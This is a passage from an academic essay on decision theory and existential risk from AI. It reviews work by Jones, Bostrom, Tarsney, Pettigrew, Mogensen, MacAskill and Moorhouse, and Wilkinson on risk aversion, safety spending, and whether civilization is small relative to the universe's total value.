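| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
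| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, a year of life at today's American standard has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway. Longer lives don't run into this limit, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. In Jones's words, mortality reductions are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

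Caring more about the future makes this effect stronger. In one example, everyone lives for a fixed number of years and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population, and Jones calculates that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. This is the double-or-destroy bet, and a risk-neutral altruist gives the same answer.

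### Paying to reduce the risk

If AI is coming anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that figure, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

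How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output a year.

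Consumption has to fall by almost a sixth in the baseline, so the spending is too large to treat as marginal. With the relative risk aversion of 2 that Jones assumes, the last dollar people give up is worth about 41% more to them than the first. Someone who ignored this difference would recommend spending too much.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The estimate for the value of a life is based on a large body of evidence, but the estimate for the effectiveness of safety spending is a guess. The model is therefore good evidence that large spending could be justified, but weaker evidence for any particular amount.

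### One curve for consumption, another for total value

In both of Jones's papers, γ describes how fast the benefit of consumption diminishes for each person, not aversion to risk in the total. His planner maximizes the expected sum of everyone's utility, so the planner is risk-neutral about total wellbeing even when γ is 3. Jones acknowledges in the first paper that such a planner treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones notes that their view could lead to stricter limits.

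Sharp curvature in the value of consumption makes the prize smaller, because rich people gain little from becoming richer. A concave valuation of total wellbeing makes it less attractive to risk what already exists, even if the prize hasn't shrunk. The next table keeps γ at 2 for consumption and adds a valuation of total wellbeing. The first column of figures comes from Jones's models, and the others apply the double-or-destroy calculation to the same prizes.

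| Prize if AI goes well | Risk-neutral about the total | Square root of the total | Logarithm of the total, if a thousandth survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Infinite consumption and half as many deaths | 30% | 17% | 5.0% |
| Twice the population, without discounting | 50% | 29% | 9.1% |

An altruist with a concave valuation should therefore accept less risk than Jones's planner and want to spend more on making AI safe.

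Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher limits by considering people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately rather than never then increases their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of universal death below 97%.

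Society can also wait while safety research lowers the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long.

Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns to extra years of life, using a relative risk aversion of 0.26, which is typical in health economics. In the simple choice between now and never, that lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. But 0.26 seems too low for a bet of this size. A person with that risk aversion would stake her life on a 60% chance of doubling the years she has left, and Bostrom doubts that many people would accept such a bet at even odds with a modest bonus.

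This curve also applies to each person separately. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. If eight billion patients had separate operations, each with a 30% chance of death, about 70% of them would almost certainly survive. Superintelligence is more like a single operation on which all eight billion lives depend. Each patient faces the same odds in both cases, but an altruist with a concave valuation of the total would prefer the separate operations.

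Suppose she values outcomes by the logarithm of all the years that people now alive will live, with a floor of a thousandth. She would accept separate operations with a risk of up to 97% each, because the total would still be almost certain to rise, but she would accept the shared operation only if its risk were below 34%. Counting future generations would lower that limit further if their existence would be secure without AI. Bostrom deliberately sets them aside and doesn't present the result as a verdict on what to do all things considered.

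### Caution that depends on the stakes

Under expected utility theory, someone can be nearly risk-neutral about grants and cautious about civilization, but only because of the shape of her utility function u, since she is always risk-neutral about u itself. An REU maximizer has a separate attitude to risk, but her risk function is the same whether the stakes are small or large. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that a reasonable person may care more about risk when more is at stake, and that neither theory allows this.

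They propose a new interpretation of weighted-linear utility theory, which economists developed decades ago. Each outcome x has a weight, g(x), as well as a utility. The value of a gamble is

Σ p(x)g(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)g(x),

which is an average of the utilities in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability times its weight. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary expected utility. If worse outcomes have higher weights, the person is cautious.

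Suppose an altruist's u is linear, and she gives extinction ten times the weight of a doubled future. The button is then worth 2p / (p + 10(1 − p)), compared with 1 for leaving it alone. She should press it only if the odds of success are at least ten to one, a probability of about 90.9%. The logarithm with a floor of a thousandth gives about the same threshold, but she doesn't have to claim that the second half of civilization's value matters less than the first. When she chooses between two grants, the possible totals are so close together that their weights are almost identical (provided the weights change smoothly), so she ranks the grants approximately by expected value. Unlike the REU maximizer, she doesn't need background uncertainty for this.

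Williamson and Bottomley also object that REU violates a principle they defend, called Betweenness: if you are indifferent between two options, you should be equally happy to let chance choose between them. Suppose an REU maximizer squares probabilities and has a linear u. She assigns a value of 1 both to one world for certain and to an even chance of four worlds or none. But if a fair coin decides which of the two she gets, she faces a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of one world and a 25% chance of four. She values that at 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, so she would give up as much as a quarter of the world to avoid a coin toss between two options she considers equally good.

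A defender of REU can reply that the coin toss changes the overall spread of outcomes, which the theory allows people to care about. The weighted theory is awkward too, because improving an outcome also changes its weight, and this can lower the value of a gamble. For example, an even chance of 0 (with a weight of 10) or 2 (with a weight of 1) is worth 2/11, or about 0.18. If the better outcome rises to 3 but its weight falls to ½, the gamble is worth only 1.5/10.5, or about 0.14, although it is now plainly better. To avoid choosing dominated options, an altruist must not let the weights fall too steeply as outcomes improve. Within that limit, the theory doesn't determine how much more weight extinction should get than a doubled future, and the odds she needs before pressing the button depend on that number.

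## A small chance of changing something enormous

Few people will hold a button that could double civilization's future or destroy it, but many more can change the odds slightly, for instance by paying for research on dangerous viruses. Suppose a donation lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion, and 100 trillion people will live after us if humanity survives. On average, the donation adds 100,000 lives. The smallness argument may seem to apply because 100,000 is tiny compared with 100 trillion.

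But the donation is small in a different way from an ordinary grant. The safe grant adds two lives to total value. The donation will almost certainly change nothing, but if it does make a difference, it will change total value by 100 trillion lives. A concave valuation is nearly straight over a small range of outcomes, but a low chance of crossing an enormous range doesn't make the valuation nearly straight over that range.

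### What a probability shift is worth

A probability shift is the difference an actor's choice makes to the probability of catastrophe. If she moves a probability of δ from catastrophe to survival, she raises the average of u by exactly

δ × [u(survival) − u(catastrophe)].

A grant that adds x lives for certain raises expected utility by about u′(W) × x, which depends only on the slope of u at the present total, W. The value of a probability shift δ depends on how much u rises between two totals that are very far apart. Halving δ halves the gain but doesn't change the two totals, so the curvature of u matters as much when δ is one in a billion as when it is one in ten.

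Suppose catastrophe has a value of 0, survival 1 and a doubled future 2. One project moves a percentage point of probability from catastrophe to survival, and another moves a point from survival to the doubled future. A risk-neutral altruist values the two projects equally. For an altruist who takes the square root of these values, survival is worth 1 more than catastrophe, but the doubled future is worth only √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 more than survival. The second project would have to move about 2.41 percentage points to match the first.

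| Valuation of total value | Points of doubling needed, if catastrophe leaves nothing | If a thousandth survives |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Square root | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| Logarithm | no number is enough | 10 |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | no number is enough | 1,998 |

She needs the same odds of success before pressing the double-or-destroy button. If she would refuse to press it at a 60% chance of success, she should also refuse a one-in-a-billion chance that someone presses it for her with those odds.

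A concave valuation doesn't always favor work against extinction. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% probability and would leave a thousandth of total value. A donor with a logarithmic valuation can either work to prevent it or save lives today. Lives saved today count whether or not the catastrophe happens, and if it does, each counts 1,000 times as much because so little else remains. On average, a life saved today is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 times as much as it would be if survival were certain. Preventing extinction is worth only 6.9 times as much as a risk-neutral donor would think. She should prefer the work on extinction only if it adds at least about 15 times as many lives, on average, as she could save today.

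The REU maximizer who squares probabilities also treats the two projects differently. Suppose civilization has a 90% chance of surviving, which includes a 10% chance of doubling. With a linear u, its future is worth 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 to her. A small increase of δ in the chance of survival adds about 1.8δ, while the same increase in the chance of doubling adds about 0.2δ. She therefore values the increase in survival about nine times as much, however small δ is. If the chance of survival were 60% and the chance of doubling 50%, she would value it only about 1.2 times as much.

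Background uncertainty made her almost risk-neutral about grants, but her uncertainty about whether civilization will survive can't make her almost risk-neutral about this donation, because the donation changes that very uncertainty. The donation also violates the independence premise, since it adds value only in cases where civilization would otherwise have been destroyed.

She needs background value that stays the same whether or not civilization survives. If the universe contains other value equal to one civilization's future, the square-root altruist needs 1.30 points of doubling instead of 2.41. With ten times as much she needs 1.05, and with a hundred times as much, 1.005. An REU maximizer needs a comparable amount of *uncertainty* about this other value, since a known amount doesn't affect her choice. Without such a background, the smallness argument doesn't apply to an individual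 who works on extinction risk, even if her effect on the probability is tiny.

### Tarsney's Necessity Theorem

Even a large independent background may not be enough when the chance of success is very small. By Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem, enough background uncertainty makes the act with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. His Necessity Theorem limits how far this goes. Let Δ(x) be the first act's chance of yielding at least x by itself, minus the second's, and let Δ⁻(x) be the size of this difference where it is negative, and zero elsewhere. The first act dominates only if

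the largest value of Δ(x) > the largest value of E[Δ⁻(x − W)].

The left side is the most the first act can add to the chance of reaching any level, and the right side is the most its disadvantages can subtract from that chance once we include the background.

Consider a sure thing that saves s lives and a long shot that has a probability p of saving an astronomical number.

1. The sure thing reaches a given total, and the long shot misses it, when W falls short of that total by no more than s and the long shot fails.
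2. The long shot can compensate only when it succeeds. It therefore adds at most p to the chance of reaching any total, however large the prize is.
3. So it can't dominate if p is clearly less than the probability that W lies in its likeliest interval of width s.

Half of W's probability lies within its interquartile range (IQR), so an interval of width s near the middle has a probability of roughly 0.5 × s/IQR, or somewhat more if the distribution has a peak. Tarsney rounds the threshold to s/IQR, which is usually accurate to within a factor of two. If the sure thing saves ten lives and the IQR is a billion lives, the long shot needs a probability of about one in 100 million.

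Tarsney also changes his earlier example so that the act could save 2,000 lives instead of two, and keeps the 50% chance of causing one death. The act then has a positive expected value once its chance of success, p, exceeds 0.00025. But with the same narrow Laplace background, it dominates doing nothing only when p exceeds about 0.0030, about twelve times the first threshold. When the act could save only two lives, the two thresholds differed by less than 1%. The next table shows the effect of widening the background.

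| Range that contains W with 95% probability | Smallest p at which the act dominates |
|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 lives | 0.00043 |
| 100,000 lives | 0.000265 |

A larger prize would barely change the first row, because 2,000 lives already exceeds almost the whole spread of W. This gives Tarsney an answer to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. If you doubt him, he promises more, until paying has positive expected value. But once your confidence in him falls below the threshold, no promise can make paying the dominant choice.

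A donor could save 100 lives for certain, or give the same money to lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion. The gift to reduce extinction risk probably dominates if the IQR of the independent background is well above 100 billion lives. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about the value of the universe is plausibly that wide, though his firm lower bound is only about a billion lives. If the gift lowered the probability by only 10⁻³⁰, the IQR would have to be more than 10³² lives for the gift to dominate.

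Below the threshold, the theorem doesn't require her to refuse the long shot. Tarsney holds that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options, so in his view she may choose either. On other theories of choice, the right choice depends on her valuation or risk function, and cautious people may disagree.

### Pettigrew's argument for earlier extinction

The discussion so far has assumed that survival is better than catastrophe, so caution favored protecting it. But some possible futures may be worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that even a moderately risk-averse altruist might then have to favor an earlier end to humanity. Pettigrew directs this argument at longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it a good one.

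Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. V is the value of a billion years in which about ten billion people at a time live extraordinarily happy lives.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | V |
| Middling | about 99% | a hundred-millionth of V |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | almost zero |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −V |

A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10,000, or a Quiet End Foundation, which uses peaceful means to raise it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. For a risk-neutral donor, the long happy future outweighs the long miserable one by 100 to 1, so she supports the Happy Future Fund.

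Now suppose she is an REU maximizer who raises probabilities to the power 1.5, so that she values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35. A small change in the probability of the worst future counts for 1.5 times its size, while a small change in the probability of the best counts for less than a two-hundredth of its size. The miserable future outweighs the happy one by about 3 to 1, so she should support the Quiet End Foundation. An expected utility maximizer would reach the same conclusion only if she thought −V about 100 times as bad as V is good.

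This result is sensitive to Pettigrew's numbers, however. REU discounts the long happy future so heavily because he assigns it a very low probability. If it had a 10% chance and the miserable future 0.1%, the ratio of their probabilities would still be 100 to 1, but happiness would outweigh misery by about 32 to 1 for the same donor. The value of the middling future matters even more. Pettigrew treats it as equivalent to a decade of the best lives. If it were equivalent to a century, this donor would support the Happy Future Fund. If it were equivalent to a millennium, so would someone who raised probabilities to the tenth power.

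Even on Pettigrew's own figures, the donor may have a better option than either charity. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the chances of the miserable future and the happy one by the same proportion, about 0.01%. A project that reduced the chance of misery by that proportion without changing the chance of happiness would be better on any risk function. Funding extinction is the best use of her money only if no such project is available at a similar cost.

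Wide enough independent background uncertainty would also reverse the result, because her REU would then approach expected value. But the spread of that uncertainty would have to be large compared with V, the value of the best future in the model. A spread of a few billion lives is ample for an ordinary grant but would make no difference here.

These replies still allow a weaker conclusion, that an altruist who is cautious about the total can't assume a higher chance of survival is better merely because the future is good on average. She also has to consider how likely the worst futures are and whether her work would make them more likely too. Pettigrew expects many readers to think the result refutes the moral theory behind it, but takes no position on whether it does.

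### Gambling on other people's behalf

Pettigrew also argues that donors who are not risk-averse should act cautiously, because their choices affect other people. Suppose eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch, so that if their leader falls, they all fall. She knows that five would go on and three would rather turn back, and she must decide without consulting them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and that anyone whose choice could harm a group should use a risk function that combines the members' attitudes to risk and gives extra weight to the more cautious.

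This adapts Buchak's principle that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm, which heat would cure, or a pulled muscle, which heat would make intensely painful. Ice would have a middling result either way, so we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Buchak suggests that reasonable people can care about the worse half of outcomes up to about five times as much as the better half. That corresponds to raising probabilities to a power of about 2.6, whereas in Pettigrew's model any power above about 1.4 favors the Quiet End Foundation. Buchak concludes that we should be very cautious on behalf of future people, since we don't know their attitudes to risk.

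Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew is wrong to apply the risk function to total welfare. An earlier version (Mogensen 2022) gives a simple example. Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have a risk function that squares probabilities, so each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep 5. But their total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed. Someone who applies their risk function to the total therefore sees no risk and flips the coin, against the wishes of both.

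If we adopt people's attitudes to risk out of respect for them, we should instead work out how good each person's prospects are by her own standards, and then combine the results. The published paper supports this with two gambles that pay the same two amounts on any given draw, but on some draws differ in who gets which. Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer the second gamble. A consequentialist, who cares only about how good the outcomes are, has no reason to prefer either. Respect for Afryea and Beom-seok requires choosing the second, so that respect must rest on something other than the value of outcomes. This is awkward for Pettigrew, whose argument is addressed to consequentialists.

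Pettigrew replied in 2023 that only the choice of *risk function* has to be justifiable to the people affected. Morality and the evidence may settle the values and probabilities, but they leave several risk functions open, and the people who bear the risk should have a say in which one we use. Mogensen answers that this duty would still need a basis other than good consequences. It would also be a strange form of respect, because if we chose the gamble that neither person wanted, we could tell them only that it maximized REU under their own risk function, when it would also do so under every other one. This answer is convincing as long as the duty is one of respect.

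Mogensen's alternative has trouble with extinction, because our choice affects who will exist. If Afryea will be born only in some outcomes, she has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't calculate how good the gamble is for her. We could assign her a welfare of zero where she doesn't exist, but Mogensen finds it incredible that nonexistent people have any level of welfare. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but that would exclude nearly everyone in the far future. Or we could assess her prospects assuming she exists, and account for the uncertainty about her existence at a separate stage. That is a problem for REU, because its verdicts depend on how we divide a gamble into stages.

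Mogensen concludes that respect for other people's attitudes to risk may have little bearing on the long-run future. If so, a risk-neutral donor has no duty to adopt the caution of people who may never be born. But a donor who is herself cautious about total welfare can reach Pettigrew's conclusion without Buchak's principle. Her own risk function still applies, even if her donation changes the odds by only one in a billion.

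## Whether a larger universe makes civilization small again

The altruist who faced the double-or-destroy button counted almost nothing except civilization's future. But if she cares about total value, she should also count the people and animals who have already lived, and any civilizations elsewhere in the universe. Together these may be worth so much that losing humanity's whole future would barely reduce the total. The smallness argument would then apply to an AI laboratory or a state as it does to a donor, and would imply that they should take almost any favorable bet on civilization.

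### Civilization as a share of everything

Let f be civilization's share of all value, and count the present total as 1. Pressing the button leaves 1 + f if it works and 1 − f if it fails. With a logarithmic valuation, the altruist should press it if

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f) > 0,

where p is the chance of success. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the condition simplifies to p > (1 + f)/2.

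| Civilization's share of all value | Chance of success needed, logarithm | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.025% | 50.05% |
| 1% | 50.25% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 50% | 63.1% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 90.9% | 99.95% |

The last row is the earlier case in which a thousandth of all value survives. In the first row, the altruist is almost risk-neutral about the end of the world.

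She would now accept one round of Tyler Cowen's game, which has a 51% chance of doubling the Earth, if civilization were worth less than about 4% of everything. The result is uncomfortable if she can keep playing. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth 999 times as much as civilization. Each win doubles civilization's value, and she stops only after six wins in a row, when its share reaches 6%. The chance of that is 1.8%, so her policy almost certainly destroys civilization.

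### The uncertainty she needs

Value elsewhere in the universe affects an REU maximizer's choice only if she is uncertain how much there is. If she squares probabilities and her uncertainty is normally distributed, she accepts a bet with a 51% chance of doubling civilization's value and a 49% chance of losing it once the standard deviation is about 14 times that value.

Stochastic dominance requires more. By the criterion in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, accepting a bet is dominant if its riskiness is no greater than the exponential size of the background. For a bet that wins or loses the same stake s, the riskiness R solves

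p × e^(−s/R) + (1 − p) × e^(s/R) = 1, which gives R = s / ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Chance of success | Exponential size needed, as a multiple of civilization's value |
|---|---|
| 50.1% | 250 |
| 51% | 25 |
| 55% | 5.0 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.46 |

For a Laplace background, the standard deviation is 1.41 times the exponential size, so a 51% bet needs a standard deviation of about 35 times civilization's value.

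These multiples assume that civilization's value is known. If it isn't, the largest possible future matters more than the average one. Suppose civilization has a 1% chance of a vast future and will otherwise add almost nothing. The background for a 51% bet must then be 25 times as large as the vast future, or 2,500 times civilization's expected value.

The theorem's condition on the left tail also matters here. It requires the altruist to give some probability to the rest of the universe being arbitrarily bad.

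### How much else there is

Tarsney gives three sources of uncertainty about the value our choice doesn't affect: past life on Earth, life elsewhere, and the outcomes of other people's choices. The third is of little use here, because most of those choices would be made in the future that the button would destroy.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that the background population to our choices is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. An earlier version of the paper (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) estimates how many animals have lived. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them die and are replaced each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived. The same calculation for vertebrates, with 10 trillion alive at any time over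 500 million years, gives 5 × 10²⁰.

Nobody knows how good or bad those lives were on average. If the altruist's uncertainty about the average vertebrate life has a standard deviation of just a hundred-thousandth of a good human life, the standard deviation for the total is 5 quadrillion such human lives. That is 50 times the value of 100 trillion future people, which is enough for a 51% bet if the distribution has the right shape. So if humanity stays on Earth, its future might be small compared with the uncertainty about the planet's past.

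If humanity settles other galaxies, the history of Earth's animals becomes negligible by comparison. Bostrom has estimated that such a civilization could support at least 10³² century-long human lives. The altruist then has to rely on other civilizations to make ours small. If settling space is possible for us, it is presumably possible for them too. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that the average inhabited planet produces 10²³ animals, and that one inhabited planet in a million gives rise to a spacefaring civilization of 10³⁵ individuals. The members of such civilizations would then outnumber the animals by a million to one.

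The universe may have plenty of room for other civilizations. We could only ever affect about 20 billion galaxies, while the observable universe contains at least several hundred billion. Tarsney cites an analysis in which the whole universe is, with 99% confidence, at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. We could therefore affect less than about 1% of all galaxies. If other civilizations did as well per galaxy as ours could, ours would account for less than 1% of all value, and the altruist with a logarithmic valuation would require at most about a 50.25% chance of success.

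But life may be so rare that we are alone in a region far larger than that. Tarsney answers that nobody has found an upper limit to the size of the universe. He adopts a prior from cosmology on which, if the universe is finite, the probability that it exceeds a given size falls by only a factor of 100 when that size is multiplied by 1,000. This is a good argument for heavy tails but a weaker one for any particular width, and his firm lower bound of a billion lives is far too small for a bet on civilization. He also says little about the possibility that the universe is infinite, in which case there would be no finite total for civilization to be a share of.

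### Views that don't simply add up value

The rest of the universe can also matter to people whose theory of value isn't additive. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option however many people the second would create. But if we include the 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, with an average welfare of zero, she prefers the second option once it would create more than about 6.7 billion people, as a total utilitarian does. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories, including some that care about equality.

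These theorems require the background to be large compared with whatever the choice affects. As Tarsney and Thomas point out, a more consequential choice leaves less of the population in the background. A choice about civilization's survival leaves only the past, distant regions, and any life on Earth that would continue without us in the background.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the size of the universe to assess views on which value has an upper bound. They count a future as half as good as the best feasible one if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best one and extinction. People often adopt bounded views to avoid extreme gambles. If value grows in proportion to the resources civilization uses well, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed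 utopia confined to our solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a bounded view doesn't avoid this result if the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, because humanity can change that value only slightly, which makes the view nearly linear in practice.

This needs a further assumption about how the valuation curves. The exponential valuation u(w) = −e^(−w/k), with k equal to civilization's value, is bounded above, but someone who holds it presses the button only if the chance of success is at least 73%, however much value there is elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion therefore holds for valuations that are nearly straight over an interval as wide as civilization's value, but not for every bounded one.

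A bound could instead apply to the *difference* humanity makes to the universe. Someone with this view can remain cautious about civilization-scale bets, since other civilizations don't count towards the bound. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, they can also end up preferring stochastically dominated options. Greaves and colleagues raised the same objection to difference-making risk aversion.

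### The Egyptology objection

The Egyptology objection, named after a narrower remark by Parfit, is that a laboratory's choice shouldn't depend on past lives or on life in galaxies that nobody will ever visit.

Tarsney replies with a story about Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and otherwise none. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. In a second version, a magic box will afterwards add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. The safe option no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. He should therefore take the gamble, even though he can't affect the box. Tarsney argues that, for a utilitarian, uncertainty about distant lives is no different from the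 box.

This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the first premise of the smallness argument, but it leaves REU maximizers with an odd problem. Suppose one who squares probabilities can press the button with a 60% chance of success, and her uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe is many times civilization's value. She should press. But if she learned exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains, she would refuse to press, whatever the amount, because with a known background she needs a 70.7% chance of success. She therefore has a reason to avoid finding out, even though nothing she could learn about the background would make pressing more likely to succeed. An altruist with a logarithmic valuation doesn't have this problem, since she changes her mind only if she learns that civilization's share of the total value is larger or smaller than she thought.

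We could avoid the objection by counting only value in the part of the universe we can affect, a proposal Tarsney and Thomas credit to Bostrom. The first of their three replies is that this abandons the simple idea that we should make the world better. It is hard to see why improving our own region should count in favor of an act that makes the whole world worse.

Second, people who share the same values can work against each other. Suppose two average utilitarians each count only people who live after their own choice. The first creates either a person with welfare 0, who dies before the second chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who lives after that choice. The second then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If the first picks the better life, the second will ignore it and create the one person at 6, so the average for the first is 3. If the first picks the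 worse life, the second will create the three people at 5 to dilute it, so the average is 3.5. The first therefore creates the worse life, although both would have preferred the better life followed by the three people.

The third reply is that even the near future contains a large background, such as the 10¹⁶ or so vertebrates likely to live in the next century whatever we do. This reply works well for grants but doesn't help much with a bet on a civilization that might have 10³² members.

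A government can also say that it acts for its own citizens, or for humanity, rather than for the universe. Tarsney argues that even people with such narrow concerns are uncertain enough for the smallness argument to cover most ordinary choices. But if only humanity counts, a bet on its survival puts nearly everything that counts at stake, and the existence of other civilizations doesn't make that bet smaller.

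### Civilizations that face the same choice

If other civilizations are like ours, their value may not be independent of ours. Suppose that either all advanced civilizations turn out well, each worth 1, or all turn out badly, each worth −1. An REU maximizer who squares probabilities then thinks our survival is good only if she is more than 70.7% confident that they turn out well, however many other civilizations there are. If their fates were independent of ours and sufficiently uncertain, she would need only slightly more than 50%. She can't set aside the doubt about whether civilizations go well, because it is also one of the main reasons the background is so uncertain.

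Other civilizations may have buttons too. If each button works or fails independently, the others' bets mostly cancel out, and the altruist can still treat her own as small. But every button might depend on the same fact. For instance, whether a certain method can control a very capable AI may be a fact about computation that is the same everywhere. In that case, the other civilizations that use the method will be destroyed if and only if ours is. An altruist with a logarithmic valuation and a tiny share of all value then needs a chance of success of (1 + a)/2, where a is the share of other value at stake on the same fact.

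| Share of other value at stake on the same fact | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% |
| All of it | no chance below 100% is enough |

This is the covariance problem again, with civilizations in place of donors.

Tarsney and Thomas assume causal decision theory, on which the altruist should consider only what her act causes, so distant civilizations always belong to the background. On some rival theories, she should also treat her choice as evidence about what others who reason as she does will choose. If 10,000 similar civilizations all press buttons that each have an independent 51% chance of success, their combined value will rise with a probability of about 98%, which makes pressing more attractive than it would be for one civilization alone. If one shared fact decides whether every button succeeds, she is in effect choosing for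 all of them, and she faces the original bet on everything. On either kind of theory, whether the risk is peculiar to us or shared matters most.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention the possibility of acausal trade, in which civilizations that never meet cooperate by predicting how the others reason. A civilization would trade first with its most valuable partners, so each additional galaxy it controlled might be worth less than the one before, even on a linear view of value.

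### Totals with no average

Wilkinson (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*: expected total value may not exist. In the paper's model, humanity spreads into clusters that the expansion of space eventually isolates from each other. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and the more clusters there are, the less likely it is that all will perish. The average cluster may be good or bad. The probability of extremely good or bad totals then falls so slowly as they become more extreme that the positive and negative parts of the expected value are both infinite, which leaves their sum undefined. If we give the model any nonzero probability, our overall expectation is undefined too. Expected value theory then can't rank any two options, even in trivial choices.

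One way out is to use a valuation that flattens quickly enough in both directions, which gives altruists a new reason to be sensitive to risk. A logarithm is flat enough for positive totals but is undefined for negative ones. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory with Invariant Value Theory, which ignores the same small probability at each end of the distribution, averages what remains, and takes the limit as that probability shrinks to zero. A version for comparing two options applies the same procedure to the difference between them. This approach violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and one could object that removing *equal* probabilities from the two ends is arbitrary.

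Stochastic dominance doesn't require an expected value to exist, so an undefined one doesn't by itself defeat the smallness argument. But in Wilkinson's model the extreme uncertainty is about our own future, which the button puts at stake. The bet then has no finite riskiness, so no background is large enough to meet the earlier criterion.

The shape of the distribution makes this worse. In the model, the chance that civilization's value exceeds some very large amount v falls roughly in proportion to 1/√v, so doubling every value multiplies that chance by only about 1.41. A button that works with probability p multiplies the chance by 1.41p, which is less than 1 unless p is above 70.7%. Below that threshold, pressing the button lowers the chance of the very best totals, so pressing can't be dominant. Neither a Laplace nor a Cauchy background changes this. Invariant Value Theory gives the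 same threshold if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even though the theory is meant to be risk-neutral.

On that theory, civilization's future isn't a small part of the total. Wilkinson shows that if the distribution leans towards good futures, any increase in the probability of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive now.

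## How much one AI laboratory can shift the probability of catastrophe

A larger universe may make civilization a smaller part of everything, but it doesn't change how far one AI laboratory can move the odds of civilization's survival. The laboratory's probability shift is

P(catastrophe, given its choice) − P(catastrophe, given the alternative),

so a negative shift makes catastrophe less likely. The alternative might be to delay a model, to add safeguards or to stop building AI altogether, and the shift depends on which of these the laboratory would otherwise do.

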